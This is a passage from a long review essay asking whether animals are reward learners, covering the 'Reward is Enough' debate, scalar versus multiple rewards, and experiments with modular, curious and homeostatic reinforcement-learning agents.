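Someone who sees animals as reward learners can accept much of the evidence so far, because working memory, habits and even inborn responses might all be ways of getting more reward. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued for this view in *Reward is Enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence and the abilities that go with it all serve to maximise reward. They listed these abilities as knowledge, learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation (quoted in artint.info's *Reinforcement Learning*).

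### The case that reward is enough

One of their examples is a squirrel whose only reward is food. To get as much food as possible, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, bury some for winter and remember where they are. If other squirrels steal from its stores, it also helps to predict and mislead them. Other squirrels are part of its environment, so learning how they behave is no different in principle from learning which branches will hold its weight. In a complicated enough world, maximizing a single reward can require many abilities, and a theory based on reward would not need a separate explanation for each.

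Games provide some evidence that this can work. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with a reward only for the result. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton recalls being impressed by how it gave up pieces for a better position, even when the benefit came much later. Nobody had programmed it to value such positions. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replies that Go is too simple and self-contained to show that the same method would work in the real world.

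The success of learning in computers has also made some biologists reconsider how animals learn. The University of Iowa's *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) describes the biologist Johan Lind's "associative learning paradox", which is that biologists tend to dismiss associative learning as too simple to produce complex behaviour in animals, while people celebrate it for producing humanlike behaviour in computers. If Lind is right, simple learning may explain more of what crows and chimpanzees do than biologists have assumed. But a computer can practise far more than any animal, so its success shows only what simple learning can achieve with enough experience. *Reward is Enough* doesn't settle the matter either. It is a thought experiment, according to lecture slides from McGill University, where Precup teaches.

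### What the claim could mean

Calling an animal a reward learner can mean that it behaves as if it were maximising some reward, that its brain computes a reward signal and learns from it, or that learning from reward explains most of what it can do. One of these claims can be true without the others. A thermostat behaves as if it were rewarded for keeping a room at 20 degrees, but it computes no reward signal and learns nothing. A fly's brain does learn from reward signals, but most of the fly's abilities may still come from inborn wiring.

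Other slides from McGill University (2022) present the newer hypothesis alongside Sutton's earlier "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. This is a claim about how to describe goals and does not require any particular mechanism in the brain. *Reward is Enough* adds that abilities exist to serve reward, but an animal can inherit such abilities, as a squirrel inherits the eyes that help it find nuts. The hypothesis could therefore be true of an animal that learned very little. Describing animals as reward learners with a few built-in goals requires evidence that they acquire most of their abilities by learning from reward.

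### Can one number represent many needs?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximising reward could produce some of the abilities on the list, such as knowledge and imitation, but object to the assumption that reward is a single number (a scalar). An animal has to eat, drink, avoid injury and find company, and these needs conflict. Silver and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and suggested that a single number could represent a weighted combination of several aims.

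Weighted combinations have a limitation, however. Suppose an animal is short of ten units of food and ten of water, and can reach only one of three places before nightfall. One has 10 units of food and no water, another has 10 units of water and no food, and the last has 4 of each. With a weight of w on food and 1 − w on water, the reward is

r = w × food + (1 − w) × water

The three places are then worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w must be at least 0.5, so one of the first two places is always worth at least 5. No fixed weighting makes the place with both food and water the most valuable, although an animal that badly needs both might do best there.

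A single number can favour the balanced place if it is not a weighted sum. One such reward is

r = log(1 + food) + log(1 + water)

The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Keramati and Gutkin's proposed reward, the fall in total deficit, has a similar effect because a large shortfall counts for disproportionately more than a small one. The table uses natural logarithms and, for the deficit, the exponents from the earlier examples (n = 4, m = 2).

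| Place | Equal weights | Weight of 0.7 on food | Sum of logarithms | Fall in total deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 food, 0 water | 5 | 7 | 2.40 | 41 |
| 0 food, 10 water | 5 | 3 | 2.40 | 41 |
| 4 food, 4 water | 4 | 4 | 3.22 | 91 |

The example therefore counts against fixed weighted sums, but not against every scalar reward. Even a weighted sum can work if the animal chooses often and the weights change with its needs. It could eat at one place today and drink at another tomorrow, averaging 5 units of each a day, which is more than it would get by always going to the balanced place.

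Vamplew and colleagues also argue that needs work on different time scales. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can put off eating for hours or days, and they conclude that one signal could not combine the two. But a signal can depend on the state of the body. It could fall sharply at an injury and only slightly for each hour without food, so the animal would deal with the injury first.

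Their argument about changing needs is more convincing. A single total may be enough for choosing between places, but an animal that stores only the total can't tell how much of it came from water when its need for water changes. Separate values for food and water, like those in the reward bases model, would let the animal adjust at once, as rats did when they suddenly needed salt.

The monkey's responses to juice and banana and the finch's song circuit suggest that the brain also keeps some of these signals separate. Even a single nutrient can involve several signals. Vamplew and colleagues point out that salt affects taste receptors, signals related to ingestion, and detectors of blood concentration. An animal that learns from several reward signals is still a reward learner, but it has more than "a few" built-in standards.

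Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that having many drives does not by itself rule out a scalar reward. They think the difficulty is that some needs set limits. For example, an animal might try to gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below a certain level.

Suppose an animal must keep its average risk of being killed at or below 1% a day. An open field offers 10 units of food a day with a 2% risk, the edge of a wood offers 4 units with a 1% risk, and its burrow offers no food and no risk. If the animal has to spend every day in the same place, it should choose the wood, because the field breaks the limit. But if it will spend half its days in the burrow anyway, it should choose the field for the other half, because that gives an average of 5 units a day at a 1% risk, while the wood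 would give only 2 units at 0.5%.

An animal that maximised an average scalar reward could not change its preference in this way. The days in the burrow would add the same amount to both plans, so whichever place was worth more before would still be worth more. This limits what a scalar reward can represent, but it matters for animals only if they have goals of this form. An animal does not need such a goal to stay within an ordinary lethal limit, because death ends all future reward and a reward learner already has reason to avoid it. An animal could also keep track of its recent risks and become more cautious after a day in the field, and a scalar reward could depend on that record. Hamidi and Deacon do not report any animal whose preferences reverse as in the example.

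### What does a newborn zebra already know?

In his 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens. According to him, psychologists have found basic processes in animals for prediction and for trial-and-error control, but none for imitation. He said that squirrels learn about the world without going to school, and that someone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence.

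Karpathy answered with the example of a zebra, which can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. An untrained reinforcement learner would begin by moving its muscles at random, and a zebra that did this "wouldn't get very far at all". Karpathy concluded that much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation, in which the brain finishes developing along lines that evolution has set. The learning that does take place mostly adjusts existing abilities. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, also from 2025, he went further and said that animals use very little reinforcement learning, mainly for physical skills.

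Patel replied that the genome is too small to contain a finished brain. He put human DNA at three gigabytes, or 24 billion bits. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome has only about one bit for every 4,000 connections. Patel suggested that evolution supplies more of a method for acquiring knowledge than the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that the genome must compress its information enormously and that it encodes some learning algorithms.

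The size of the genome limits how much detailed knowledge an animal can inherit, but an inborn gait fits easily within that limit. A short set of instructions can build a circuit and repeat it many times, and a circuit that moves four legs in rhythm needs far less information than a map of the savannah. Few animals can run as soon as a zebra, but others also start life with useful skills. Newly hatched chicks, for example, peck without training.

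Sutton and Karpathy disagree less about learning than these examples suggest. Sutton doesn't object to prior knowledge, as long as the animal has a goal to check it against. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals, unlike language models, do not learn from examples of correct actions. A parent can show its young what to do but can't move their muscles for them. Sutton says much the same about babies, who may want to copy a sound but have no example of the movements that produce it. Young zebra finches also lack such an example when they practise a song they have memorised.

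Patel also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. The hunt involves so many steps, from finding the seal to making the meat safe to eat, that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction. Imitation may add little for squirrels, but people owe much of what they can do to culture.

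Sutton himself also gives reward a smaller role in learning than the term "reward learner" implies. He divides an agent into a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its situation, and a model of what its actions lead to. He says the model is "not learned from reward", because the agent builds it by acting and seeing what happens. Reward is a small but crucial part of what the model must predict. If he is right, an animal may learn most of what it knows about the world by predicting events, and use reward mainly to decide what to do with that knowledge.

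Experiments with artificial networks suggest that evolution can make an animal learn faster without giving it any visible skill at birth. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated natural selection in networks that learn. In each generation they trained every network briefly, tested it, and bred from the three that did best. The offspring inherited slightly altered copies of the weights their parents had before training, so they inherited nothing their parents had learned. The researchers set the goal and let evolution change only the starting weights, whereas Ackley and Littman's agents had evolved their own goals.

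In one task, a network had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps. Networks that only learned or only evolved reached 1,000. Networks that combined 2,000 generations of evolution with brief learning lasted 5.3 steps on average, no better than the 6.9 steps of untrained networks. But they had come to push the pole in consistent ways, and they pushed in the same direction as the successful networks slightly more often than chance.

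The other task was to learn facts about plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly. The networks learned from correct answers, without reward. After 4,000 generations of evolution, they were still no better at the task before training, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved.

These results fit Patel's suggestion better than they fit the zebra example, because the networks inherited a head start in learning but no ability they could use at once. They also learned faster in a task without reward, so the result is evidence about innate preparation for learning in general. The journal eLife, which published the work with its reviews, judged the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison to show how much selecting the best networks contributed. Another pointed out that earlier researchers had used nearly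 the same method. The networks also inherited all their weights, which a genome could not specify, and evolved on the exact task they later had to learn.

### Could any observation count against it?

Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objects that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He complains that its proponents offer no specific evidence and only point out that known solutions are consistent with maximising reward. Vacslav Glukhov's reply, *Reward Is Not Enough* (also the title of Byrnes's essay), traces the idea to economists' picture of people as maximisers and to radical behaviourism.

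We can illustrate Roitblat's objection with a reward that is 1 for whatever an animal did at each moment and 0 for everything else. Every animal maximises this reward perfectly. By this definition, the Brelands' raccoon was maximising its reward when it spent minutes rubbing coins together instead of earning food. Such a reward fits every possible observation, so we can't use it to predict what the raccoon will do next.

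The claim that an animal behaves as if it maximised a reward becomes testable once one restricts what the reward can depend on. Hamidi and Deacon cite a theorem by Bowling and colleagues, who proved that a suitable reward exists only if an agent's preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
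- **Independence:** its preference between two options does not change when each is combined with the same third option in the same proportion.
- **Continuity:** if it ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** its preferences treat delay in a way that fits discounting.

A bird that consistently chose seeds over berries, berries over worms and worms over seeds would violate transitivity. The change of preference between the field and the wood would violate independence. Someone could still defend the reward description by saying the bird was hungrier in one test, so the researchers would have to specify beforehand which differences between situations count.

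To test whether a brain learns from a particular reward, researchers need evidence of that reward besides the behaviour they want to explain. For example, if the Brelands' pigs rooted at coins because they found rooting rewarding, they should also learn to press a panel for a chance to root, even if pressing had no effect on when food came. If they never learned to press, that would be evidence that rooting at the coins was an inborn response.

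It is harder to test whether learning from reward explains most of what an animal can do, because "most" depends on how one counts abilities. Running could be one ability or a separate one for every kind of ground. But researchers can test particular abilities by raising animals without any chance to learn them from reward. Chicks that had never had dust still made the movements of dust-bathing, which counts against reward learning as the explanation of that behaviour. Rats, by contrast, have no inborn tendency to press levers but will learn to do so for food. Reward also cannot explain some learning. For example, Collins found that people can become more likely to repeat a mistake they have made before.

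On these tests, reward learning explains many arbitrary actions that animals learn, but it explains much of their early behavior poorly, and later in life it competes with other kinds of learning. Adding more built-in goals can always make the description fit again, but the description explains less with each added goal that nobody has tested separately.

### Putting goals first

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues start from what a person is trying to do at the moment. They criticise reinforcement learning for treating an organism as something that merely reacts to events and accumulates a history of rewards. In their theory, a goal combines an outcome the person cares about, a way of noticing progress towards it and a plan of action. These goals are usually not innate. Hunger, for instance, can lead someone to adopt the goal of eating a sandwich,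 but the person can also ignore the hunger and finish another task first.

The theory divides mental life into choosing a goal and pursuing it, with value assigned differently in each phase. While choosing, people weigh costs and benefits carefully. Once they have chosen, progress towards the goal releases dopamine and matters more than whether the goal was worth choosing. O'Reilly and colleagues use this to explain why someone can agonise over which task to begin and then spend hours playing solitaire. They also suggest that depression may involve difficulty selecting goals, since even a very depressed person can become absorbed in an activity after starting it.

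Some researchers argue that working backwards from a goal takes less computation than imagining where every action might lead. A person who has three options at each of ten steps would have to compare 59,049 sequences. Someone who wants to be at the station by noon can start from the station and consider only the trains that arrive in time. Working backwards helps less when many different actions lead to the goal.

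This is a plausible account of how people organise their behaviour, but it doesn't replace reward learning. In the theory, dopamine still strengthens the actions that bring progress, and people choose goals partly by how rewarding they expect the outcome to be. The theory mainly challenges the idea that the same values guide an animal before and after it commits to a goal. Researchers could test this by offering people a slightly better alternative just before or just after they commit to a task. If the theory is right, people should switch much less often after committing, even when switching carries no penalty. A simple reward learner would have no reason to switch less after committing.

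O'Reilly and colleagues admit that much of their motivation comes from everyday anecdotes, such as O'Reilly's habit of crossing the street as early as possible both on the way to a place and on the way back, as if crossing were progress in itself. Their theory also fits the finding that dopamine rises as animals approach a reward they fully expect, though other theories can explain this too. They recognise that "goal" could become as empty a term as "reward" if it meant anything that drives behaviour, and they try to avoid this by building explicit computer models.

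### Staying alive without maximising

Hamidi and Deacon question whether animals maximise anything. Their paper builds on work by David Abel and colleagues, who criticised three assumptions of reinforcement learning. One is that theorists can focus on the environment and say little about what makes something an agent. Another is that an agent can stop learning once it finds a solution, whereas animals have to keep adapting. They also doubted that a scalar reward could capture every goal.

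Hamidi and Deacon propose an alternative based on evolution. A species can survive without being the best possible at anything, as long as enough of its members stay alive and reproduce. Evolution therefore keeps producing new ways of living as well as improving old ones. Some theories suggest that a single brain works similarly, generating many patterns of activity and keeping those that work. An animal that learned this way might look for a course of action that was good enough, and keep trying new ones even when the old one still worked.

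They also argue that evolution produces ways of living that can't be ranked on one scale. Grass and grasshoppers both survive, and neither is better at it in any useful sense. In their view, this is a failure of completeness, so no scalar reward could represent the goal. This is a good reason not to treat evolution as a search for one best organism, but it has little bearing on an individual animal. A grasshopper doesn't have to choose between ways of living, and it can still compare two leaves.

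Hamidi and Deacon trace the origin of goals further back than the argument that a learner needs some standard it did not learn. Researchers can explain rewards by the body's setpoints and setpoints by evolution, but evolution requires organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon suggest that the first such organisms arose when two chemical processes each produced the conditions the other needed. In their example, one process makes catalysts and the other encloses them in a container, which keeps them together and allows the container to be rebuilt after damage. Such a system could succeed or fail at preserving itself before anything had a brain or a reward signal. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they have not shown how a similar process could start evolution within a brain.

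## Do several drives or strategies make artificial agents more robust?

Engineers can build hybrid agents, which combine reward learning with innate goals, innate responses or other decision strategies, and compare them with simpler agents. The comparison depends on whether robustness means adapting when the world changes, keeping several conflicting needs satisfied, or not pushing one measure so far that everything else suffers. An agent that does well at one of these may still fail at another. For example, a cleaning robot might be able to find its charger after someone moves the furniture, but spend so much time charging that it doesn't clean.

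### One network or one for each need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared an agent that had one learning network for all its needs with an agent that had a separate network for each. Both were placed in a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. They could move in four directions and see only the 3 × 3 block of squares around them. Each agent had four internal variables, one for each resource. A variable rose when the agent reached a square containing its resource and fell by 0.004 on every step. All four started at 0.5 and had a setpoint of 5.

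The resources never ran out, so an agent that stayed in one corner would have kept raising one variable while the other three fell. A variable at its setpoint took 1,250 steps to drain to zero, which gave the agent time to visit the other corners.

Both agents used deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action with a neural network instead of storing it in a table. The single network's reward was the fall in total deficit across all four variables. Each of the modular agent's four networks received the same information as the single network, but its reward depended on only one variable. The four smaller networks together had about as many adjustable connections as the single network (1.09 million), so the modular agent had no advantage in size.

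The modular agent chose a move by adding up the values its networks gave to each one. Suppose that only food and water matter, and the networks give these values:

| Move | Food network | Water network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| East | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| South | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| West | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The agent goes east, although east doesn't have the highest value in either network. If thirst tripled the water network's values, south would win by 1.8 to 1.7.

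Each agent had one life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its needs grew. Agents usually start by moving at random, then do so less often. Dulberg and colleagues varied the length of this exploratory period from one step to 10,000. The single network benefited from a longer period, but the length made almost no difference to the modular agent. Even with hardly any random movement, the modular agent did at least as well as the best single-network agents. It also reached stable levels sooner, while the single network overshot its setpoints at first. The researchers chose settings such as the discount to suit the single network, which makes the modular agent's success more convincing.

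Halfway through the agents' lives, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, a level the agents had never experienced. The modular agent kept its other three variables stable, but the single-network agent did not and showed no clear recovery.

Part of this failure may come from the reward formula rather than from having only one network. The total deficit was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. When the other variables are at their setpoints, correcting a shortfall of one unit earns a reward of 1. With one variable stuck 15 units too high, the same correction earns

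√(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

The single network therefore lost nearly all its reward for looking after the other needs. The modular agent's rewards for those needs did not change, because each depended on only one variable. A fairer comparison would give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

The same group extended the work in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), which compared the two designs in a variety of environments, including some that changed over time. Modular agents coped better with the changes and still kept their variables in balance as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes these advantages to better exploration and more efficient representation of what the networks had learned.

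### Why separate networks explore

The modular agent explores because its networks favor different actions. When the agent is short of food, the food network can determine its direction and lead it to places that the water network would not have chosen. Dulberg and colleagues describe this as exploitation for one module and exploration for another. The water network still learns from what happens on the way, so if the agent passes water, that network can use the information later.

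They offered this as a hypothesis in the 2022 paper, but the single network also receives the levels of all four variables, so it too can learn to go to different places as its needs change. The difference is probably greatest early on, when four networks with different rewards and starting values often favour different moves. In the worm-foraging simulations described earlier, the designers had to add a novelty bonus to keep the agent moving. Here the conflict between needs seems to have had a similar effect without a bonus.

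Adding values also has a drawback. Each network learns by Q-learning, which estimates future reward on the assumption that the agent will always take that network's preferred action from the next step onwards. But another network's values may determine the next action. The food network might assign a high value to a step towards food even if the agent will immediately turn back towards water, so the agent could waste time going back and forth. This mattered little in the grid world because the agents heavily discounted future rewards. With their discount of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one. The problem could matter more in a world that required long journeys.

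The needs in the 2022 experiment were also simpler than those of real animals. The designers chose them, gave them equal setpoints, and supplied a separate resource for each. Salty food relieves an animal's hunger but increases its thirst, and the animal may not be able to tell which need a new food will affect. Dulberg and colleagues hoped to test their agents in richer three-dimensional worlds and suggested that another learner could decide how much influence each network should have.

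Later work on homeostatic agents discusses the modular design but does not repeat the comparison. Yoshida and colleagues present the design as an extension of homeostatic reinforcement learning in which needs compete when the agent selects an action. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes the comparison's result and an experiment by Yoshida's group in which a simple reward for capturing food failed to produce homeostatic behaviour. That failure supports giving an agent some standard for balance but doesn't show that each need requires its own network.

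Dividing a network can help even when the agent has only one goal. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* tested agents that had to navigate with incomplete information. Agents with more specialised modules were better at learning the task and at handling new versions of it. Their modules had different functions, such as estimating the situation and controlling movement, rather than different needs. Some of the benefit of Dulberg's design could therefore come from specialisation in general.

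### Several learners with one goal

Agents can also combine several ways of pursuing the same goal. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (Jang and Kim, 2025) describes an agent built from five versions of the deep Q-network. The versions differ in how they explore and estimate value. One learns the whole range of rewards that might follow an action instead of just the average.

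The agent chose actions by a weighted sum of the five sets of values, and gave more weight to versions with smaller recent prediction errors. Jang and Kim based this on evidence that the human brain weighs planning against stored values by their reliability. Leaving out some smoothing, the weight of version i is proportional to

exp(−Lᵢ/T)

Here Lᵢ is the version's squared prediction error, and T controls how much differences in error affect the weights. If T is 1 and two versions have squared errors of 0.5 and 1.5, they receive 73% and 27% of the weight.

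Jang and Kim tested the agent on 26 Atari video games whose rules changed every 200,000 steps. Some changes replaced up to 40% of the agent's actions with random ones, and others changed the goal. In *Frostbite*, for example, the player normally jumps between ice floes to build an igloo and earns a large bonus for entering it. Under the changed goal, the player had to keep jumping and surviving, and the igloo no longer mattered.

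No single version of the deep Q-network was best in every game, or even in every phase of the same game. An agent that combined five varied learners came first in 50.5% of comparisons. Rainbow, a single agent that merges most of the same improvements into one network, came first in 10.6%. A version of the combined agent that used Rainbow in place of the five learners came first in 22.6%, so variety seems to have helped.

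Choosing the right learner contributed less than one would expect from the design. When Jang and Kim had the agent choose among its learners at random, it did about as well as with its usual method. In another test, the two learners that the system rated most reliable included the best one 51% of the time, compared with 40% for two picked at random from the five. Prediction error is an imperfect guide to skill, because a learner that expects no points and never earns any makes no prediction errors.

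Jang and Kim suggest that much of the benefit came from how the learners trained. Learners in a group can get worse when they train on one another's experience, because each sees many situations that its own choices would not have produced. The new system assigned each experience mainly to a learner that already predicted it well, which kept the learners different without letting them interfere too much with one another. The results therefore support having several strategies in a changing world, but give little support to the system's way of choosing between them.

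### Pavlovian responses for drones

In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) propose giving Pavlovian responses to drones and other autonomous machines, with radio signals as cues. They tested the proposal in one simulated area of 24 by 36 metres, where four agents had to locate a radio transmitter while avoiding obstacles and one another. Some zones had no GPS, which made the agents less certain of their own positions. Some openings, called gates, gave them a clear line to the transmitter. The Pavlovian part of the system received a reward of 5 for entering a gate, −5 for entering a zone without GPS, and −2 when something blocked the signal.

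The agents combined the resulting Pavlovian values with ordinary action values. Guidi and colleagues note that the Pavlovian term has to differ between actions. Adding the same amount to every action available in a place would not change the agent's choices. The term therefore favoured moves towards gates and discouraged moves towards areas without GPS.

In 60 runs, agents with Pavlovian values learned the task much sooner and ended up with more direct routes than agents with ordinary reward learning alone. They did best when they also had a model that let them practise on simulated experience. The model helped little at first because the agents had to build it from experience, whereas the Pavlovian cues helped from early on.

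This experiment was more a test of learning speed than of robustness, because the transmitter stayed in the same place and the cues remained useful throughout training. The Pavlovian agents presumably also had more information, since the rewards for gates and GPS indicated which places were worth visiting. A harder test would move the transmitter so that the gates led away from it. Agents that kept approaching the gates would be in much the same position as Hershberger's chicks, which drove their food away by walking towards it.

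Guidi and colleagues' full proposal also includes an internal state, such as battery level or the urgency of a mission, that would change how strongly an agent learns from different rewards, but they report no test of it. They also leave it to future work to let agents share learned cues and to find better ways of shifting control between planning and stored values.

### Curiosity in a virtual fish

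Bodily needs and Pavlovian cues give an agent something to do when there is food to find or danger to avoid. Curiosity could help it learn about the world at other times, but there are many ways to turn curiosity into a reward signal. Researchers can compare these by testing which produce realistic behaviour in virtual animals.

*Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in which a young zebrafish cannot move its head. Stripes drift past as if a current were carrying the fish backwards, and swimming has no effect on them. A real fish tries to swim, gives up for a while, and then tries again.

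In one study, researchers built a virtual fish with five movable joints and gave it various intrinsic rewards, which depend on what the agent experiences or learns rather than on success at a task. Some rewarded the fish for events it failed to predict. Others rewarded disagreement among several models of the world, or improvement in the fish's predictions. None of these rewards produced stable switching between effort and rest, and the fish eventually swam all the time or stopped altogether.

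Keller and colleagues' own reward, called 3M-Progress, compares two models. The fish learns the first in ordinary water, where swimming moves it, and this model then stays fixed. It builds the second while its head is held still. The mismatch between their predictions is ε, and the reward is

r = |ε̄ − ε|

where ε̄ is a running average of recent mismatch. When the fish swims, the old model predicts movement and the new one does not, so ε is high. When it rests, both models predict the same drift and ε is close to 0.

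Suppose ε is 1 during swimming and 0 during rest. After a long swim, the average is close to 1, so the fish gets almost no reward for swimming more and a reward of almost 1 for stopping. After a long rest, the average is close to 0 and swimming becomes rewarding again. A small penalty for effort also encourages the fish to rest.

This reward produced regular switching within 10 million steps. The virtual fish's behaviour and network activity also matched recordings from real fish better than the alternatives. The recordings covered both neurons and astrocytes. Astrocytes are brain cells that accumulate signals of failed swimming, which helps real fish give up.

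The close match is less surprising because Keller and colleagues designed the reward with this mechanism in mind. They also matched each recorded cell to the artificial unit that resembled it most, which makes a good fit easier to obtain. The fish needed a memory of normal water, which suggests that curiosity may work better when an agent has expectations about its usual surroundings. Resting and then trying again could save energy if swimming sometimes starts to work again, but the study did not test whether the virtual fish benefited in this way.

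### Twenty rewards for a virtual fly

A larger comparison had a different winner. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained virtual fruit flies with 20 intrinsic rewards. The fly had a realistic simulated body but chose among only seven ready-made actions, such as walking forward, turning left and grooming. After each fly had made 50 million decisions, the researchers put it on a virtual ball in darkness and compared it with nine real flies in the same situation.

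The best match came from a reward called DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". It trains an agent to have several distinct ways of behaving, or skills. The agent receives the number of a skill, z, and its reward for taking action a in situation s is

r = log q(z | s) − log π(a | s, z)

Here q is the probability that a separate network assigns to the correct skill from the fly's sensory information alone, so the first term is higher when a skill leads to recognisable experiences. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, this term rises from −2.30 to −0.11. The symbol π is the probability that the fly takes action a, so the second term rewards less likely actions and stops each skill from becoming too rigid.

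Kutscher and colleagues tested whether they could predict the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead from activity in the flies' brains or artificial networks. They also made the prediction from the flies' movement alone. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Fly | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
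| Never Give Up, a curiosity reward | 65.4% | 66.3% |

The researchers emphasise that internal activity was about 1.10 times as accurate a predictor as movement in both the real flies and DIAYN. But the DIAYN fly was much more predictable than a real fly on each measure, and Never Give Up came closer to the real flies' percentages. Other comparisons support DIAYN more strongly. Its skills varied in how much they favoured left or right turns, as individual flies do, and its network activity was related to speed and turning in a similar way to real flies' internal activity.

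Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a fly might keep one style of exploring while the population contains many, so that flies collectively cover more ground. This would make a population more robust without making any individual more flexible. In the experiment, however, the researchers fixed each virtual fly's skill for the whole 30-minute session.

Nine of the 20 rewards produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. These flies, and the fish that swam constantly or stopped, show that adding curiosity does not automatically produce flexible behaviour. The two studies identify rewards that make agents behave like animals in particular situations, but neither tested whether those rewards help an agent survive a change in its environment.

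### People and the noisy TV

Animal curiosity may also be a poor model for a robust agent. AI researchers describe a "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for novelty or surprise gets stuck watching something random, such as television static, because the static is always unpredictable even though there is nothing useful to learn from it.

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested whether people have this weakness. They analysed the choices of 57 people who moved between pictures by selecting one of three discs. A chain of six pictures led to a prize, but one choice at the fourth picture led to a region of 50 other pictures. In that region, two discs led at random to another of its pictures, and the third led back to the chain.

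Participants knew that there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and they had to find a prize five times. The task was designed so that each person would keep finding the same prize. Someone who had found 2 francs had a reason to look for more, while someone who had found 4 francs did not.

People who found the 2-franc prize explored the most, and their searches did not get shorter over the later rounds. People with better prizes spent less time in the random region, but some who already had 4 francs still went there. Poor memory cannot easily explain this, since 30 of the 57 people could later reconstruct the whole path to the prize.

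The researchers compared three possible rewards for exploring. Surprise depends on how improbable the next picture is. With 50 equally likely pictures, it stays at −ln(1/50), or about 3.9, even after a person has learned the odds. Information gain depends on how much a person learns about where actions lead, so it fades as the person learns the odds. Novelty depends on how rarely a person has seen a picture, and each of the 50 random pictures can remain much rarer than the few on the path to the prize.

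A model with a reward for novelty explained people's choices best. By the final round it predicted more than 60% of individual actions, compared with 33% by chance. But it had about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it as a summary of behaviour, not necessarily a description of how people think. The clearest evidence of distraction comes from people who had nothing more to win, because the 2-franc group knew that better prizes existed and so had good reason to keep searching.

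The same kind of novelty reward that rescued the simulated worm-foragers can therefore distract people in a world with a large random region. An agent rewarded for information gain would eventually stop exploring this region, but it would have to estimate what it has learned, which may be harder than counting what it has seen. A large enough prize from one source also partly restrained the pursuit of reward from another, as one would hope if several drives are to protect an agent from excess.

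### Several goals as a protection against excess

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, argue that animals rely on having several drives or strategies to protect them from proxy failure. Proxy failure occurs when an agent pursues a measure so effectively that it moves away from what the measure was meant to represent. Eating, for example, is normally a good proxy for fitness, but it stops being one when an animal eats without limit.

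Kurth-Nelson and colleagues treat needs such as feeding, drinking and mating, each with its own circuit in the hypothalamus, as imperfect proxies for fitness. An animal that balances these needs should do better than one that pursues a single need as far as possible, because the demands of one interrupt the others. People also adopt many other goals and can form new ones when they cannot achieve the old ones. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues describe addiction and rumination as cases in which a person gets stuck on one goal.

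They also apply the idea to groups of agents. Suppose a population of agents evolves by playing rock-paper-scissors. If all the agents play rock, a mutant that plays paper will take over, followed by one that plays scissors, and the cycle repeats. No single simple strategy can beat a varied population, so its members must find something new. They think AI systems should likewise have different objectives and ways of working.

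This argument rests on examples rather than an experiment comparing agents that have one goal with agents that have several. Addiction is also evidence that having many goals is not enough, since people have many goals and still become addicted. If an agent adds up the values of its goals, one goal with unlimited value can outweigh all the rest. For example, small rewards for charging and avoiding collisions will not restrain a robot that also earns a million points for every room it cleans.

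Several goals can also share a weakness. If three of them depend on the same faulty sensor, its errors may mislead the agent on all three. Having different goals protects the agent best when they fail in different circumstances and none can permanently dominate the others.

### What a setpoint limits

A setpoint can stop a goal from dominating by removing the benefit of excess. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward for each unit of food it stores. It always gains by collecting more, and going from 100 units to 1,000 adds 900 to its reward. With a setpoint of 100 and the squared deficit used earlier, the same increase would bring a punishment of 810,000. If extra food does no harm, a designer could instead use a reward that stops rising at 100, so the agent neither gains nor loses by having more.

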